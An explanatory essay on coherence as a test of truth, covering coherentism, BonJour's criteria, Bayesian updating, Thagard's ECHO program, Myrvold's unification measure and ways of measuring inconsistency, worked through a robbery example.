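# Coherence as a test of truth for theories that cannot be checked directly

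## What is a coherence test, and when is one needed?

A coherence test is a way to judge a claim by how well it fits with other claims: whether they contradict it, make it more probable, explain it, or are explained by it. Detectives, historians and scientists all use coherence tests, mostly when they cannot check a claim directly. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Erik Olsson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a simple example in which John was at the scene of a robbery when it happened, owns a gun of the type the robber used, and deposited a large sum in his bank account the next day.

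None of the three facts is decisive on its own. Bystanders were at the scene too, many people own guns, and people who have just sold a car also deposit large sums. None of the facts follows logically from the other two, either. But together they look bad for John, because the gun and the money make it more likely that he did it, and therefore that he was there. In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis used this idea to define a coherent (he said "congruent") set of claims as one in which each claim becomes more probable assuming the rest are true. A. C. Ewing had earlier required each claim to follow logically from the others, a standard that hardly any set of everyday beliefs meets.

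In the broad sense, coherence is the degree to which claims are consistent, support one another and explain one another. Consistency alone is weaker, since it requires only that the claims not contradict one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* gives the example of the beliefs that Joan is sitting, that 2+2=4 and that tomorrow is Wednesday, which are consistent but do not support or explain one another.

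A coherence test is needed when a claim can't be checked directly, as when no camera filmed the robber's face. Some claims concern things too small or too strange to see. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* quotes Catherine Elgin's example of the positron, which physicists accept because physics would be much less coherent without it. They see only a track in a detector, and they need theory to read the track as a positron. Other claims concern the past, where coherence can't always help. Either Jane Austen wrote exactly ten sentences on November 17th, 1807 or she did not, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* uses this case to show that some truths may fit no better with anyone's beliefs than their rivals do. Claims about the future can often be checked eventually, but too late for someone who has to decide now. Sometimes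 the facts are available, but the person judging them lacks the expertise to assess them. A juror who hears two ballistics experts disagree about John's gun can't redo their tests, but she can notice that one of them has contradicted himself.

### Three ideas with one name

The modest view is that coherence is evidence of truth, so claims can be more likely to be true when they fit together. Someone can accept this and still think that observation is stronger evidence and that coherent theories are sometimes false. Philosophers call a measure of coherence truth-conducive if a higher score implies a higher probability of truth, other things being equal.

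Coherentism, a bolder view, holds that beliefs are justified by cohering with other beliefs and that no privileged set of beliefs supports the rest. The coherence theory of truth goes further still, holding that a claim's truth consists in its belonging to a coherent system. Most philosophers have given up that theory, largely because it seems to count too many claims as true. For example, "I am a coffee cup" coheres very well with "I am in the kitchen cupboard" and "I weigh 7 ounces". The theory's defenders reply that only systems people actually believe count.

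Brand Blanshard argued in 1939 that because coherence is the test of truth, truth must itself consist in coherence. If truth were instead a match with objective facts, he reasoned, a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might fail to match them, and coherence would then be no test of truth. Nicholas Rescher replied that this argument works only if the test is infallible. A good test can sometimes give the wrong result, as good medical tests do. Physicists of the late 1700s had excellent reasons to believe Newton's physics, and it was still wrong. Whether coherence leads to truth is a real question only if coherent beliefs can be false.

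### The regress of reasons

Coherentism grew out of an old puzzle about reasons. Suppose someone says that Fred will die soon because he has an untreatable cancer, then admits that she only has a hunch about the cancer. Her reason no longer supports her prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* concludes that a belief cannot get support from another belief that has none. So every reason seems to need a further reason, which needs another in turn.

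In *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, Laurence BonJour (1978) set out four possible outcomes for the chain. It may stop at beliefs that have no support, which makes every belief that rests on them arbitrary. It may go back forever, which seems to require a person to hold infinitely many beliefs. It may circle back to where it began. Or it may stop at beliefs supported by something other than further beliefs.

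Foundationalists choose the last outcome, and call the beliefs where the chain stops basic beliefs. A typical example is a person's belief that she has a headache. Strong foundationalists think basic beliefs have enough support by themselves to count as knowledge. Weak foundationalists think they have only a little, and that coherence supplies the rest. In their view, coherence can strengthen claims that already have some credibility of their own, but it can't create credibility from nothing. Critics of both versions argue that if a belief is basic because, say, nobody can doubt it, we still need a reason to think that beliefs of that kind tend to be true, and asking for that reason starts the chain again.

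Coherentism seems at first to rely on circular reasoning, which can't justify a belief because it assumes what it is meant to prove. In his 1985 book *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, BonJour answered that this objection wrongly treats justification as a chain of beliefs. In an ordinary argument, people trace one belief to another until they reach something both sides accept. But when the question is whether a whole outlook deserves belief, he held, we should assess all the beliefs together, and each one is justified by the coherence of the system. The usual comparison is with the stones of an arch, which hold one another up. Opponents reply that the system's coherence still comes from beliefs that support one another in circles, so the original objection may apply to the entire system.

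Otto Neurath's *Protocol Sentences* (1932) introduced an image that people still use. It compares scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never put it in dry dock. Scientists compare each new sentence with what they already accept. If it conflicts, they either reject it (Neurath's example is a report that lions in Africa sing only in major scales) or change the system to make room for it. Observation reports can also be rejected. Neurath imagined a scholar, Kalon, who writes with both hands at once. His left hand records that he saw nothing in the room except a table, and his right hand that he saw nothing except a bird. Both are first-hand reports, but they contradict each other, so at least one must be rejected.

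W. V. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) describes all of a person's beliefs together as a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. Someone who has an experience that conflicts with her belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street might give up that belief. She could instead keep it by deciding that she had hallucinated. She could even give up a law of logic, though this is much less likely. Quine concluded that a person can hold on to any statement whatever happens, if she makes drastic enough changes to her other beliefs.

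A failed prediction does not by itself show which belief is wrong, so even theories that can be checked by observation need some judgment of overall fit. A determined believer can also always restore consistency with an ad hoc assumption, one that has no support of its own and is added only to remove a difficulty. Counting contradictions will not detect such a repair.

BonJour later abandoned coherentism, and by 1999 he was calling it "pretty obviously untenable, indeed hopeless" (quoted in Norton 2020, *Coherentism and the Material Theory of Induction*). Even its defenders have mostly given beliefs close to experience a special role, to answer the objection that a coherent system could have no connection to reality. Depending on how they describe that role, they may end up as weak foundationalists. These objections to coherentism don't rule out the coherence test, because a detective can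 treat the fit between John's gun and John's money as evidence without holding that fit is the source of all justification.

### BonJour's five criteria

To run the test one has to know what counts as coherence, and BonJour's book gives the best-known list. In plain words:

1. The beliefs must not contradict one another.
2. They should not make one another improbable. Believing something while also believing that it is extremely unlikely breaks no law of logic, but it counts against the system.
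3. The more inferences run between the beliefs, and the stronger those are, the better.
4. The system should not fall apart into separate clumps with little connection between them.
5. The fewer unexplained anomalies, the better.

Many of the links come from explanation, since a good scientific theory ties very different events to a few principles. Later writers, especially Paul Thagard, centered their accounts on explanatory coherence, which comes from claims explaining evidence or one another. BonJour thought other links count as well. Bruce Hauptli (2013), in *Lectures on BonJour’s The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5*, retells BonJour's example of a mouse three feet from the foot of a four-foot pole with an owl on top. Pythagoras's theorem lets one infer that the owl is five feet from the mouse, but it does not explain why the owl is there.

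The criteria sound sensible but are hard to apply. Robert Fogelin objected that the demand for consistency is so strict that probably no one's beliefs meet it. Consistency is also hard to check. Hauptli's notes quote a calculation that an ideal computer, running at the fastest speed physics could allow, would need some twenty billion years to go through a truth table for 138 independent claims. Cleverer methods than a truth table are often much faster, but they aren't guaranteed to be quick. The third criterion tends to favor bigger systems simply because they have room for more connections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coherentism suggests correcting for this by dividing the number of connections by the number of beliefs.

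The worst difficulty is that BonJour does not say how to weigh the criteria against one another when one theory has more connections and another has fewer anomalies. Norton's example is the quantum theory of the early twentieth century, which explained a great deal but was logically inconsistent. By the first criterion it was not coherent at all, yet its explanatory links were about as good as any in physics. BonJour called his own treatment of coherence an "evasion", though a justified one, and wrote that the work of finding a clear basis for comparing systems had "scarcely been begun". Until the criteria are weighted, two people can apply the same five to the same two theories and disagree about which is more coherent without either making a mistake.

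### Some probability

Probability theory can make at least part of this more exact. It needs only a few ideas, and John's case can illustrate all of them. Suppose that any of 1,000 men, including John, could have committed the robbery, that exactly one did, and that we know nothing else. The probability that John is guilty is then 1 in 1,000.

A conditional probability, written P(A | B), is the probability that A is true given that B is true. It equals the probability that both are true divided by the probability that B is true. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 men, including the robber, own the right type of gun. The probability that John is the robber, given that he owns one, is 0.001 divided by 0.05, or 2 percent.

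Odds express a probability as the ratio of the chance that a claim is true to the chance that it is false. John's odds started at 1 to 999, and the gun raised them to 1 to 49.

The likelihood ratio measures the push that a piece of evidence gives. It says how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The robber was certain to own such a gun, while only 49 of the 999 innocent men do, about 4.9 percent, so the ratio is about 20. The rule for updating, a form of Bayes's theorem, is short:

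new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose also that the robber had an even chance of banking the money the next day, that 10 of the innocent men happened to make a large deposit that day, and that 10 of the innocent men happened to be at the scene.

| Fact about John | Innocent men it is true of | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt from this fact alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the right type of gun | 49 of 999 | about 20 | 2% |
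| Deposited a large sum the next day | 10 of 999 | about 50 | 5% |
| Was at the scene | 10 of 999 | about 100 | 9% |

Each fact on its own leaves the probability of John's guilt below 10 percent. But multiplying the three ratios together brings the odds to about 102 to 1, a probability of 99 percent.

That multiplication is valid only if the facts are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether John is guilty, learning one fact doesn't change the probability of another. In symbols, with H for guilt and E₁ and E₂ for two of the facts, P(E₂ | E₁, H) = P(E₂ | H), and the same holds with innocence in place of H. The facts don't have to be independent when we don't know whether John is guilty. In that case, finding the gun makes the deposit more likely, because it makes it more likely that he is the robber. Conditional independence requires that the facts be connected only through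 his guilt.

The independence assumption can easily fail. Suppose the 10 innocent men who made large deposits are all gun dealers banking their takings, and each owns a gun of the right type. The numbers in the table would not change. But once we know that John made a large deposit, his gun is no further evidence against him, because every innocent man who made such a deposit owns one too. We therefore have to drop the gun's factor of 20. If presence at the scene is still independent of the rest, the odds that John is guilty fall from about 102 to 1 to about 5 to 1, a probability of 83 percent. The same problem arises when witnesses agree because they have talked to each other.

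We call probabilities "consistent" if they obey the rules used here. Statisticians often call them "coherent", but a person's probabilities can be coherent in that sense even when the claims they are assigned to are unrelated.

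## How do we decide which theory explains more?

In the 1840s the English historian and philosopher of science William Whewell argued that a theory earns far more credit for explaining a kind of fact its author was not thinking about than for explaining the facts it was made to fit. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, explained the orbits of the planets and then also the precession of the equinoxes, a slow wobble of the Earth's axis that had seemed unrelated to orbits. Whewell called this the consilience of inductions, because conclusions from unrelated classes of fact had "jumped together". He reasoned that someone can always adjust a false theory to fit one class of facts, but that it would take an extraordinary accident for the theory to fit a second class as well.

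Niiniluoto (2016) connects Whewell's idea with the common demand that a good hypothesis explain several independent phenomena. But in most disputes, each theory explains something the other can't, so we need a way to score them.

### Thagard's seven principles

Paul Thagard (1989), in *Explanatory coherence*, offered seven principles for judging rival explanations and a computer program, ECHO, that applies them. He revised the principles in 1992, when he added the one on competition, and restated them in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* (1997). In plain words:

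1. Symmetry: two claims fit each other equally well. Conditional probabilities are different. The robber was certain to own the right type of gun, but a man who owned one had only a 2 percent chance of being the robber.
2. Explanation: a hypothesis coheres with what it explains, and hypotheses that explain something together cohere with each other. The more of them it takes, the weaker each link. John's guilt explains his bank deposit by itself, while an innocent story may need a car, a buyer and a reason for the buyer to pay in cash.
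3. Analogy: similar hypotheses that explain similar facts support each other. Darwin compared natural selection, which explains new species, with the selection by breeders that explains new varieties of farm animal.
4. Data priority: reports of observations have some credibility of their own. A dial reading counts for something before any theory explains it, though scientists may still throw it out.
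5. Contradiction: contradictory claims pull apart, as "this ball is black all over" and "this ball is white all over" do.
6. Competition: two hypotheses that explain the same fact count as rivals unless some explanation connects them. A meteorite and a fall in sea level could both have helped to kill the dinosaurs, but scientists generally treat them as alternatives.
7. Acceptability: whether to accept a claim depends on how it fits with all the others. A hypothesis also loses credit if most of the relevant evidence remains unexplained. An economic theory that covers the stock market crashes of 1929 and 1987 but no other crash is an example.

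The principle of explanation creates most of the links. It also penalizes ad hoc assumptions without anyone having to identify them, because a theory that needs a new assumption for each fact it can't otherwise explain uses more hypotheses per explanation. Thagard's principle of data priority brings his view close to weak foundationalism.

### Counting by hand

*Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) defines coherence as a number we can calculate. We sort all the claims into accepted and rejected. Two claims that cohere have a positive constraint between them, which we satisfy by accepting both or rejecting both. Two claims that conflict have a negative constraint, which we satisfy by accepting one and rejecting the other. Each constraint has a weight, and the coherence of a sorting, W, is the total weight of the constraints it satisfies. The best sorting has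 the highest W.

Suppose the police have a second suspect, Bill, and know that only one man committed the robbery. They have four observations:

- John deposited a large sum the next day.
- A neighbor saw John come home that night with a heavy bag.
- The robber knew the code for the alarm, and both men used to work in the building.
- Bill left town that night.

"John did it" explains the first three observations, and "Bill did it" explains the last two. We assign 1 point to each explanation, 4 to the contradiction between the two hypotheses, and 2 to each observation we accept.

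With six claims there are 64 ways to sort them. We can ignore most of these, because rejecting an observation costs 2 points and never wins back more than 2. That leaves four sortings to compare:

| Hypotheses accepted | Explanations (out of 5) | Contradiction (out of 4) | Observations (out of 8) | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John only | 3 | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Bill only | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Both | 5 | 0 | 8 | 13 |
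| Neither | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The theory that John acted alone wins narrowly, but the ranking depends on the weights. If the contradiction is worth 1 point instead of 4, that theory scores 12 and the theory that both men did it still scores 13, so we would convict two men of a crime that only one of them committed.

### How ECHO works

A large theory has too many possible sortings to try them all, just as its truth table has too many rows to check for consistency. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that finding the most coherent sorting is NP-hard in general, so probably no method can solve every case quickly. ECHO searches for a good sorting without trying them all.

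The user enters the claims into ECHO and states which hypotheses explain what, which claims contradict each other and which are observations. ECHO makes a node for every claim. It puts a positive link between claims that cohere and a negative link between claims that contradict each other or compete. If two hypotheses explain a fact together, the program links both to the fact and to each other, but more weakly than it would link a hypothesis that explained the fact alone. A special evidence node has a positive link to every observation.

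Each node has an activation between −1 (full rejection) and 1 (full acceptance). The evidence node always stays at 1, and the others typically start at 0. In every cycle, ECHO first works out each node's net input, by multiplying the activation of each neighboring node by the weight of the link to it and adding up the results. Then it updates all the nodes at once:

if the net input is positive: new = old × (1 − decay) + net × (1 − old)

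if it is negative: new = old × (1 − decay) + net × (old + 1)

Thagard chose default values of 0.04 for positive links, −0.06 for negative links and 0.05 for decay. In the first cycle, the activations of the four observations about the robbery rise to 0.04. In the second cycle, activation spreads to the hypotheses. John's is supported by three observations and rises to 0.0048, while Bill's is supported by two and rises to 0.0032. After that, each hypothesis also lowers the other's activation, and John's has the larger effect because its own activation is higher. The cycles continue until the activations stop changing, which is called settling.

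With a single negative link of the default strength, this network settles with John at about 0.53 and Bill at about 0.18. Both are above zero, the usual threshold for acceptance, so the program wrongly accepts both, as the hand count did when the contradiction had too little weight. Doubling the strength of the negative link moves John to about 0.72 and Bill to about −0.53.

No one has proved that a network of this kind will settle, or that it will find the best sorting if it does. But by 1997 Thagard and his colleagues had run ECHO on more than a dozen scientific and legal cases, some with over 150 claims, and every network had settled in fewer than 200 cycles. Thagard and Verbeurgt also compared this kind of network with a slower method that guarantees at least 87.8 percent of the highest possible W. Except for ties, the two gave equivalent results.

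### Oxygen against phlogiston

ECHO's best-known case is the dispute over what happens when things burn. For most of the eighteenth century, chemists thought that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier's theory that burning things take in oxygen replaced this view in the 1780s. Thagard took his inputs, six hypotheses for each theory and eight observations, from Lavoisier's argument against phlogiston. Some of the observations were about calcination, in which a metal turns into a powdery calx such as rust.

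| Observation | Does oxygen explain it? | Does phlogiston explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Burning gives off heat and light | Yes | Yes |
| One burning body can set fire to another | No | Yes |
| Things burn only in pure air | Yes | No |
| A burned body gains exactly the weight of the air it absorbs | Yes | No |
| Metals undergo calcination | Yes | Yes |
| Metals gain weight in calcination | Yes | No |
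| The surrounding air loses volume in calcination | Yes | No |
| A calx fizzes when it turns back into metal | Yes | No |

Thagard entered two contradictions between the oxygen and phlogiston theories into ECHO, one between their accounts of burning and one between their accounts of calcination. ECHO accepted the oxygen hypotheses and rejected the phlogiston hypotheses.

That is the right answer, but the test was easy. Oxygen explains seven of the eight observations and phlogiston explains three, so simply counting them gives the same result. The list of observations also came from the oxygen side. It leaves out the fact that metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. Phlogiston chemists could explain this, since on their theory all metals contain phlogiston, and Lavoisier had no comparable explanation. Including it would probably not have changed the result, but the omission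 shows that a theory's score depends on who draws up the list.

### Choosing the links and the facts

The user, not ECHO, decides whether a hypothesis explains a fact. The user also decides what counts as one fact, and this choice can change which hypothesis wins. Suppose we replace "Bill left town that night" with three observations: he bought a train ticket, he emptied his apartment and he stopped answering his phone. Bill's guilt explains all three. By the earlier scoring, Bill now gets 20 points and John 19, although the police have learned almost nothing new.

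Thagard saw this problem and advised analysts to go into enough detail to show how the theories' explanations differ, and to "analyze all theories at the same level of detail". That rules out splitting Bill's departure into parts while leaving John's deposit whole. But the rule depends on the analyst's honesty, and even honest analysts may disagree about what counts as the same level of detail.

He had a better answer to the worry that the weights are arbitrary. For most of the major examples he ran ECHO 1,000 times, varying the strengths of the positive and negative links and the decay between 0.01 and 0.1. The program performed well as long as the positive links were weak relative to the negative ones. But he did not test the links themselves, which stayed as the analyst had drawn them.

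Another difficulty is that ECHO's links join only two claims at a time. Suppose that "John is a gun dealer" and "gun dealers bank their takings on Mondays" explain why John made a deposit on Monday, but only when taken together. If we accept the first claim and reject the second, we can no longer explain the deposit, but the link between John's job and his deposit still adds to the score. *A fuzzy measure for explanatory coherence* makes this objection in general form and proposes a different score, which rises with the degree to which the explaining claims and the fact they explain are all true together.

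Another problem with linking hypotheses that explain something together is that anyone could attach an irrelevant claim to a good theory and say that the two jointly explain the evidence. Thagard replied that the principle covers only explanations that scientists actually propose. A physicist who said that general relativity and today's baseball scores together explain the motion of the planets would, he wrote, "be laughed off the podium". He is no doubt right, but this relies on the audience to catch the error, since ECHO would accept the input.

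### Why unification might be evidence

So far we can measure how much a theory explains, but we have no reason to think that this measure is connected to truth. In *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003), Wayne Myrvold found a reason in probability theory. On his account, a unifying theory makes facts that otherwise seem unrelated informative about one another.

His main example is the planet Mars, which takes 1.88 years to go around the sky and periodically appears to move backward. In an Earth-centered system like Ptolemy's, Mars travels on a small circle that is itself carried around the Earth on a larger one. An astronomer can set the two speeds independently, so the time Mars takes to go around the sky doesn't determine how often it appears to move backward. In Copernicus's system it does, because Mars appears to move backward when the Earth overtakes it. If Mars takes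 1.88 years to circle the Sun, the Earth must overtake it every 1 / (1 − 1/1.88) = 2.14 years, which is what astronomers observe.

Myrvold measures how informative two facts are about each other with the formula

I(E₁, E₂) = log₂ [ P(E₁ and E₂) / (P(E₁) × P(E₂)) ]

This is zero if the facts are independent and positive if each makes the other more probable. The degree to which a hypothesis H unifies them is the increase in this quantity when we assume H:

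U = I(E₁, E₂ | H) − I(E₁, E₂)

Now let the support that evidence gives to H be the logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies H's probability. It follows from Bayes's theorem that

support from both facts = support from E₁ + support from E₂ + U

Unification is therefore part of the evidence for a theory, even if we don't assume that nature is simple or prefer unified theories from the start.

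Myrvold's later paper, *On The Evidential Import of Unification* (2016), uses an example that shows the size of the effect. We receive two reports of ten coin tosses, and both read HHHTTHTHHT. Either both describe the same ten tosses of a fair coin, or they describe separate tosses of two fair coins. Suppose the first hypothesis starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Neither report alone favors either hypothesis, because any sequence of ten has a probability of 1 in 1,024 on both. But two matching reports are 1,024 times more probable if they describe the same tosses. I is 10 on that hypothesis and about 1.02 before we assume it, so U is about 8.98. All of the support therefore comes from unification, which multiplies the probability by 2^8.98, or about 506, and raises it from 0.1 percent to 51 percent.

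The formula also handles Bill's train ticket, empty apartment and silent phone. Each of these facts already made the others more likely, because they tend to occur together when someone leaves town. Unlike ECHO, the formula corrects for this overlap through its unification term, so the total support is the same however finely we divide the evidence.

Critics complained that the formula leaves out explanation. Marc Lange pointed out in 2004 that a hypothesis can make two facts informative about each other without explaining either. Einstein proposed in 1905 that light comes in packets, or quanta. On a rival hypothesis, light does not come in quanta, but by coincidence everything we observe is as if it did. Both hypotheses connect the same phenomena, but Lange held that Einstein's gets more support from them because it traces them to a common origin.

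In reply, Myrvold distinguished how much the evidence raises a hypothesis's probability from how probable the hypothesis is overall. In the coin case, one hypothesis is that two separate coins happened to give the same sequence. The matching reports multiply its probability by 506 too, but it remains unattractive because it started at 1/1,024 of the probability of the two-coin hypothesis. On this view, a common origin adds to the boost only through the connections it creates between the facts.

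Lange's other example is a patient with two symptoms, which could come from one disease that causes both or from two diseases that cause one each. Myrvold answered that if each symptom is equally likely under both explanations, the symptoms support both equally, and the choice depends on whether the single disease is more common than the combination of the other two. A doctor who always prefers one disease to two will therefore sometimes be wrong.

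The arithmetic is sound, but the starting probabilities need some other basis. Ptolemy knew that the planets' motions were oddly tied to the Sun's. He kept the Earth still because the physics of his day seemed to rule out a moving one, which gave him a reason to assign the rival theory a low starting probability. Some philosophers add that Myrvold counts only evidence within a theory's own subject. If theories that trace many facts to a common origin have usually succeeded in other subjects, that success is also evidence.

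Explanation may also be useful as a shortcut. Peter Lipton suggested that people who are bad at estimating probabilities can often get near the right answer by asking which hypothesis explains more. Myrvold accepts this as a rule of thumb but would drop it when it conflicts with the probability calculation. Thagard sees the difficulty in the calculation itself, because realistic cases need a great many conditional probabilities that nobody has.

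### Deeper mechanisms

Whewell wrote that "no example can be pointed out, in the whole history of science," of consilience favoring a hypothesis that later proved false. Thagard (2006), in *Coherence, Truth, and the Development of Scientific Knowledge*, gives phlogiston as a counterexample. Chemists introduced it to explain burning and then extended it to rusting and breathing, which look nothing like fire. Even Whewell's favorite examples, Newton's gravitation and the wave theory of light, have since been replaced by other theories.

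Thagard therefore looks for depth as well as breadth. A theory broadens when it explains new facts, and deepens when something else explains why the theory works. Finding the stolen money in John's garage would broaden the case against him, while finding that he owed money to a violent lender would deepen it by explaining why he committed the robbery.

Scientists usually deepen a theory by finding a mechanism made of smaller parts. According to the germ theory, microbes cause infectious diseases. Biologists later discovered how viruses enter cells, copy themselves and disrupt the cells' work, and they had evidence for these processes besides the diseases themselves. Thagard proposes that if a theory is the best explanation available, keeps explaining new facts and gains a deeper mechanism of this kind, we can reasonably conclude that it is at least approximately true. Nobody ever found a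 mechanism underlying phlogiston or caloric (the fluid that heat was once thought to be).

The word "approximately" matters here because later work can support a theory while contradicting part of it. Physicists deepened the theory of atoms by finding their parts, although atoms by definition had none. General relativity explains why Newton's law works so well, but contradicts his assumption of absolute space and time. Thagard answers that most of the atomic theory's claims about matter survived, and that Newton's predictions are very close for small masses and low speeds.

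Thagard explains the pattern by arguing that the world is built in layers and that scientists study each layer with different instruments, so a false theory would be unlikely to fit what they find at the layer below. This is plausible, but the historical evidence for it is thin. Thagard says he knows of no broadened and deepened theory that turned out mostly false, which is the same kind of evidence Whewell offered for consilience. Thagard does not count how many theories passed the test and how many of those later failed. Deepening also tends to come late. The germ theory, natural selection and the atomic theory were all credible before anyone knew the mechanisms beneath them.

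### Scoring theories in psychology

Psychologists have recently adapted Thagard's method to their own field, where theories are often vague and hard to compare. Their version, IMEC, a package for the statistical language R, leaves out analogy, competition and the links between hypotheses that explain something together. The developers object to those links because a physical predisposition and the death of a spouse may jointly explain someone's depression without either making the other more plausible.

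By default, IMEC gives an explanation a weight of 1, an observation 2 and a contradiction 4, the same weights as in the hand count of John and Bill. The program assigns a probability to every way of sorting the claims into accepted and rejected, and more coherent sortings get higher probabilities. A claim's score is the total probability of the sortings that accept it, and a theory's score is the average score of its hypotheses. Scores run from 0 to 1, but the developers warn against reading a theory's score as the probability that it is true.

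One of their examples compares two theories of intelligence that explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The traditional explanation is a single general ability. A newer one, mutualism, is that separate abilities help one another grow during childhood. IMEC scores mutualism at 0.788 and general ability at 0.504. Halving the weight of one disputed finding barely changes the result. But if researchers discovered a biological basis for general ability, its score would rise to 0.836 and mutualism's would be 0.782. Perhaps the best use of such a tool is to identify which discoveries would change the verdict.

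The scores still depend on what the user enters. Darwin's theory scores 0.820 against creationism's 0.445 when the two are compared. If the user counts only Darwin's two core hypotheses, his theory scores 0.999. Creationism also scores 0.999 when it has no rival, provided the user agrees that "God made it so" explains the facts. If the user instead enters just two of those facts as contradicting creationism, the extinction of species and the nearly simultaneous changes in living things around the world, its score falls to 0.39.

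## How much should contradictions count against a theory?

On the strict view, a single contradiction refutes a theory. If a theory implies that John was at home at nine and also that he was not, one of those claims is false, so the theory can't be wholly true. Newman, in *Eliminating Inconsistency in Science*, treats this as obvious and wonders what people who believed such theories were thinking.

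In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, including ones unrelated to it. Suppose we accept both "John did it" and "John did not do it". From the first it follows that either John did it or the moon is cheese. The second rules out that John did it, so the moon is cheese. Priest, Tanaka and Weber (2026), in *Paraconsistent Logic*, call a logic explosive if any contradiction implies any conclusion, and most of the standard rivals to classical logic are explosive too.

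The first point is true but weak. An encyclopedia that gives two dates for the same battle isn't wholly true either, but we would still look things up in it. The second point matters only if people reason that way, and some logics don't allow it. In 1980 Nicholas Rescher and Robert Brandom proposed giving up the rule that any two claims imply their conjunction. As the philosopher Bryson Brown explains, each claim then has only its own consequences, so "John did it" and "John did not do it" can't be combined to prove anything about the moon. This is a serious loss, because most scientific arguments combine premises. For example, nobody can use the law of gravitation to work out where a planet will be without also knowing where it was before.

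A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but not how much. Thagard's ECHO treats it as a negative link whose strength the user chooses, and so far we have no basis for choosing it.

### Counting conflicts

The simplest approach is to count the contradictions. *Measuring Inconsistency through Minimal Inconsistent Sets* (Hunter and Konieczny, 2008) defines this count as the number of minimal inconsistent sets among a theory's claims. A minimal inconsistent set is a group of claims that can't all be true, but that would be consistent if we removed any one of them.

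Suppose the police have five statements about the night of the robbery. John's wife says he was at home, which the guard directly contradicts. Her statement also conflicts with the camera evidence and John's statement taken together, because if John's car was at the scene and he was with his car, he wasn't at home. The five statements therefore contain two minimal conflicts, one between two statements and one among three.

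| Statement | Conflicts it belongs to | Share of blame |
|---|---|---|
| Wife: John was at home at nine | 2 | 5/6 |
| Guard: John was at the scene at nine | 1 | 1/2 |
| Camera: John's car was at the scene at nine | 1 | 1/3 |
| John: "My car was with me all evening" | 1 | 1/3 |
| Alarm company: the alarm went off at nine | 0 | 0 |

The last column uses Hunter and Konieczny's preferred score, which divides one unit of blame for each conflict equally among the claims in it. The wife gets 1/2 from the first conflict and 1/3 from the second. Hunter and Konieczny proved that this rule gives the same result as the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. They also proved that it is the only rule that meets five modest conditions. For example, a claim in no conflict must get no blame, and the shares must add up to the number of conflicts.

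A claim with a high share of the blame can still be true. If the guard mistook another man for John, and John lied about his car because he had lent it to a friend, then John's wife told the truth. A claim's share is high if it belongs to many conflicts, or to conflicts among only a few claims, so an honest witness who contradicts several mistaken witnesses will get much of the blame.

The count also depends on how we write the claims down. Suppose one witness says "the robber was tall and wore a hat", and another says "the robber was not tall and wore no hat". These statements form one minimal conflict. If we split each at the "and", we get two conflicts, one about his height and one about the hat, although the witnesses have told us nothing more. Hunter and Konieczny defend this sensitivity for some uses. If a customer lists two requirements for a computer system, we may want to know how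 many of them we can't deliver. But the sensitivity is a serious flaw when we compare theories, because a critic can multiply a rival's contradictions by splitting its claims, much as the police could strengthen the case against Bill by splitting his departure into three facts.

### Why small conflicts are worse

Some contradictions are also more serious than others. Hunter and Konieczny use an example from Kevin Knight in which we believe that one ticket in a lottery will win, but also believe of each ticket that it will lose. These beliefs can't all be true. The contradiction is glaring with two tickets but hardly seems to matter with a million, even though each case counts as one contradiction.

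Probability theory explains the difference. If m claims form a conflict, at least one is false whatever the facts are, so at most m − 1 are true. The probabilities of the claims add up to the number of them we should expect to be true. Therefore

P(claim 1) + P(claim 2) + … + P(claim m) ≤ m − 1

and the claims can't all have a probability above (m − 1)/m. For John's wife and the guard, that limit is 1/2. If we think one of them is 90 percent likely to be right, we can give the other no more than 10 percent. The two-ticket lottery involves three claims, so the limit is 2/3. With a million tickets it is 0.999999, and we can be nearly certain of every claim in the inconsistent set.

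One of the four measures that *Towards Large-scale Inconsistency Measurement* (2015) compares is based on this limit. Another adds up 1/size for every conflict, so smaller conflicts count for more. Neither measure follows from the simple count, and the choice can change the score a great deal. *Inconsistency Measures for Relational Databases* (2019) gives the example of a small database that scores 1, 3, 2, 2 and 7 on five measures. The first measure gives 1 to any inconsistent database. The second counts the minimal conflicts, and the third weights them by size, which gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2. The fourth is the smallest number of entries we could delete to remove every conflict. The fifth finds the largest number of entries for which any selection of that size is free of conflict, and subtracts it from the total. Here that number is zero, because one entry breaks a rule by itself, so the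 score is the total of 7 entries.

These figures are all correct, since each measures something different. But anyone who penalizes contradictions, whether when scoring a forecaster's probabilities or training an AI system, has to decide what to measure.

### Choosing what to keep

We can ask which claims to keep instead of scoring the contradictions. Nicholas Rescher's method starts with claims he called truth-candidates, which have something in their favor but may be false. We find every maximal consistent subset, meaning a consistent group of candidates that would become inconsistent if we added any other. Then we choose the most plausible group.

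The five statements about John have three such groups:

- the guard, the camera, John and the alarm company
- the wife, the camera and the alarm company
- the wife, John and the alarm company

In *On Inferences from Inconsistent Premises* (1970), Rescher and Manor distinguished between conclusions that follow from at least one group and conclusions that follow from every group. Accepting all of the first kind is too generous, because it lets us conclude both that John was at home and that he was at the scene. Accepting only the second kind is too strict, because it leaves us with the time of the alarm and very little about John. They therefore proposed ranking the groups by some criterion and accepting what follows from all of the top-ranked ones.

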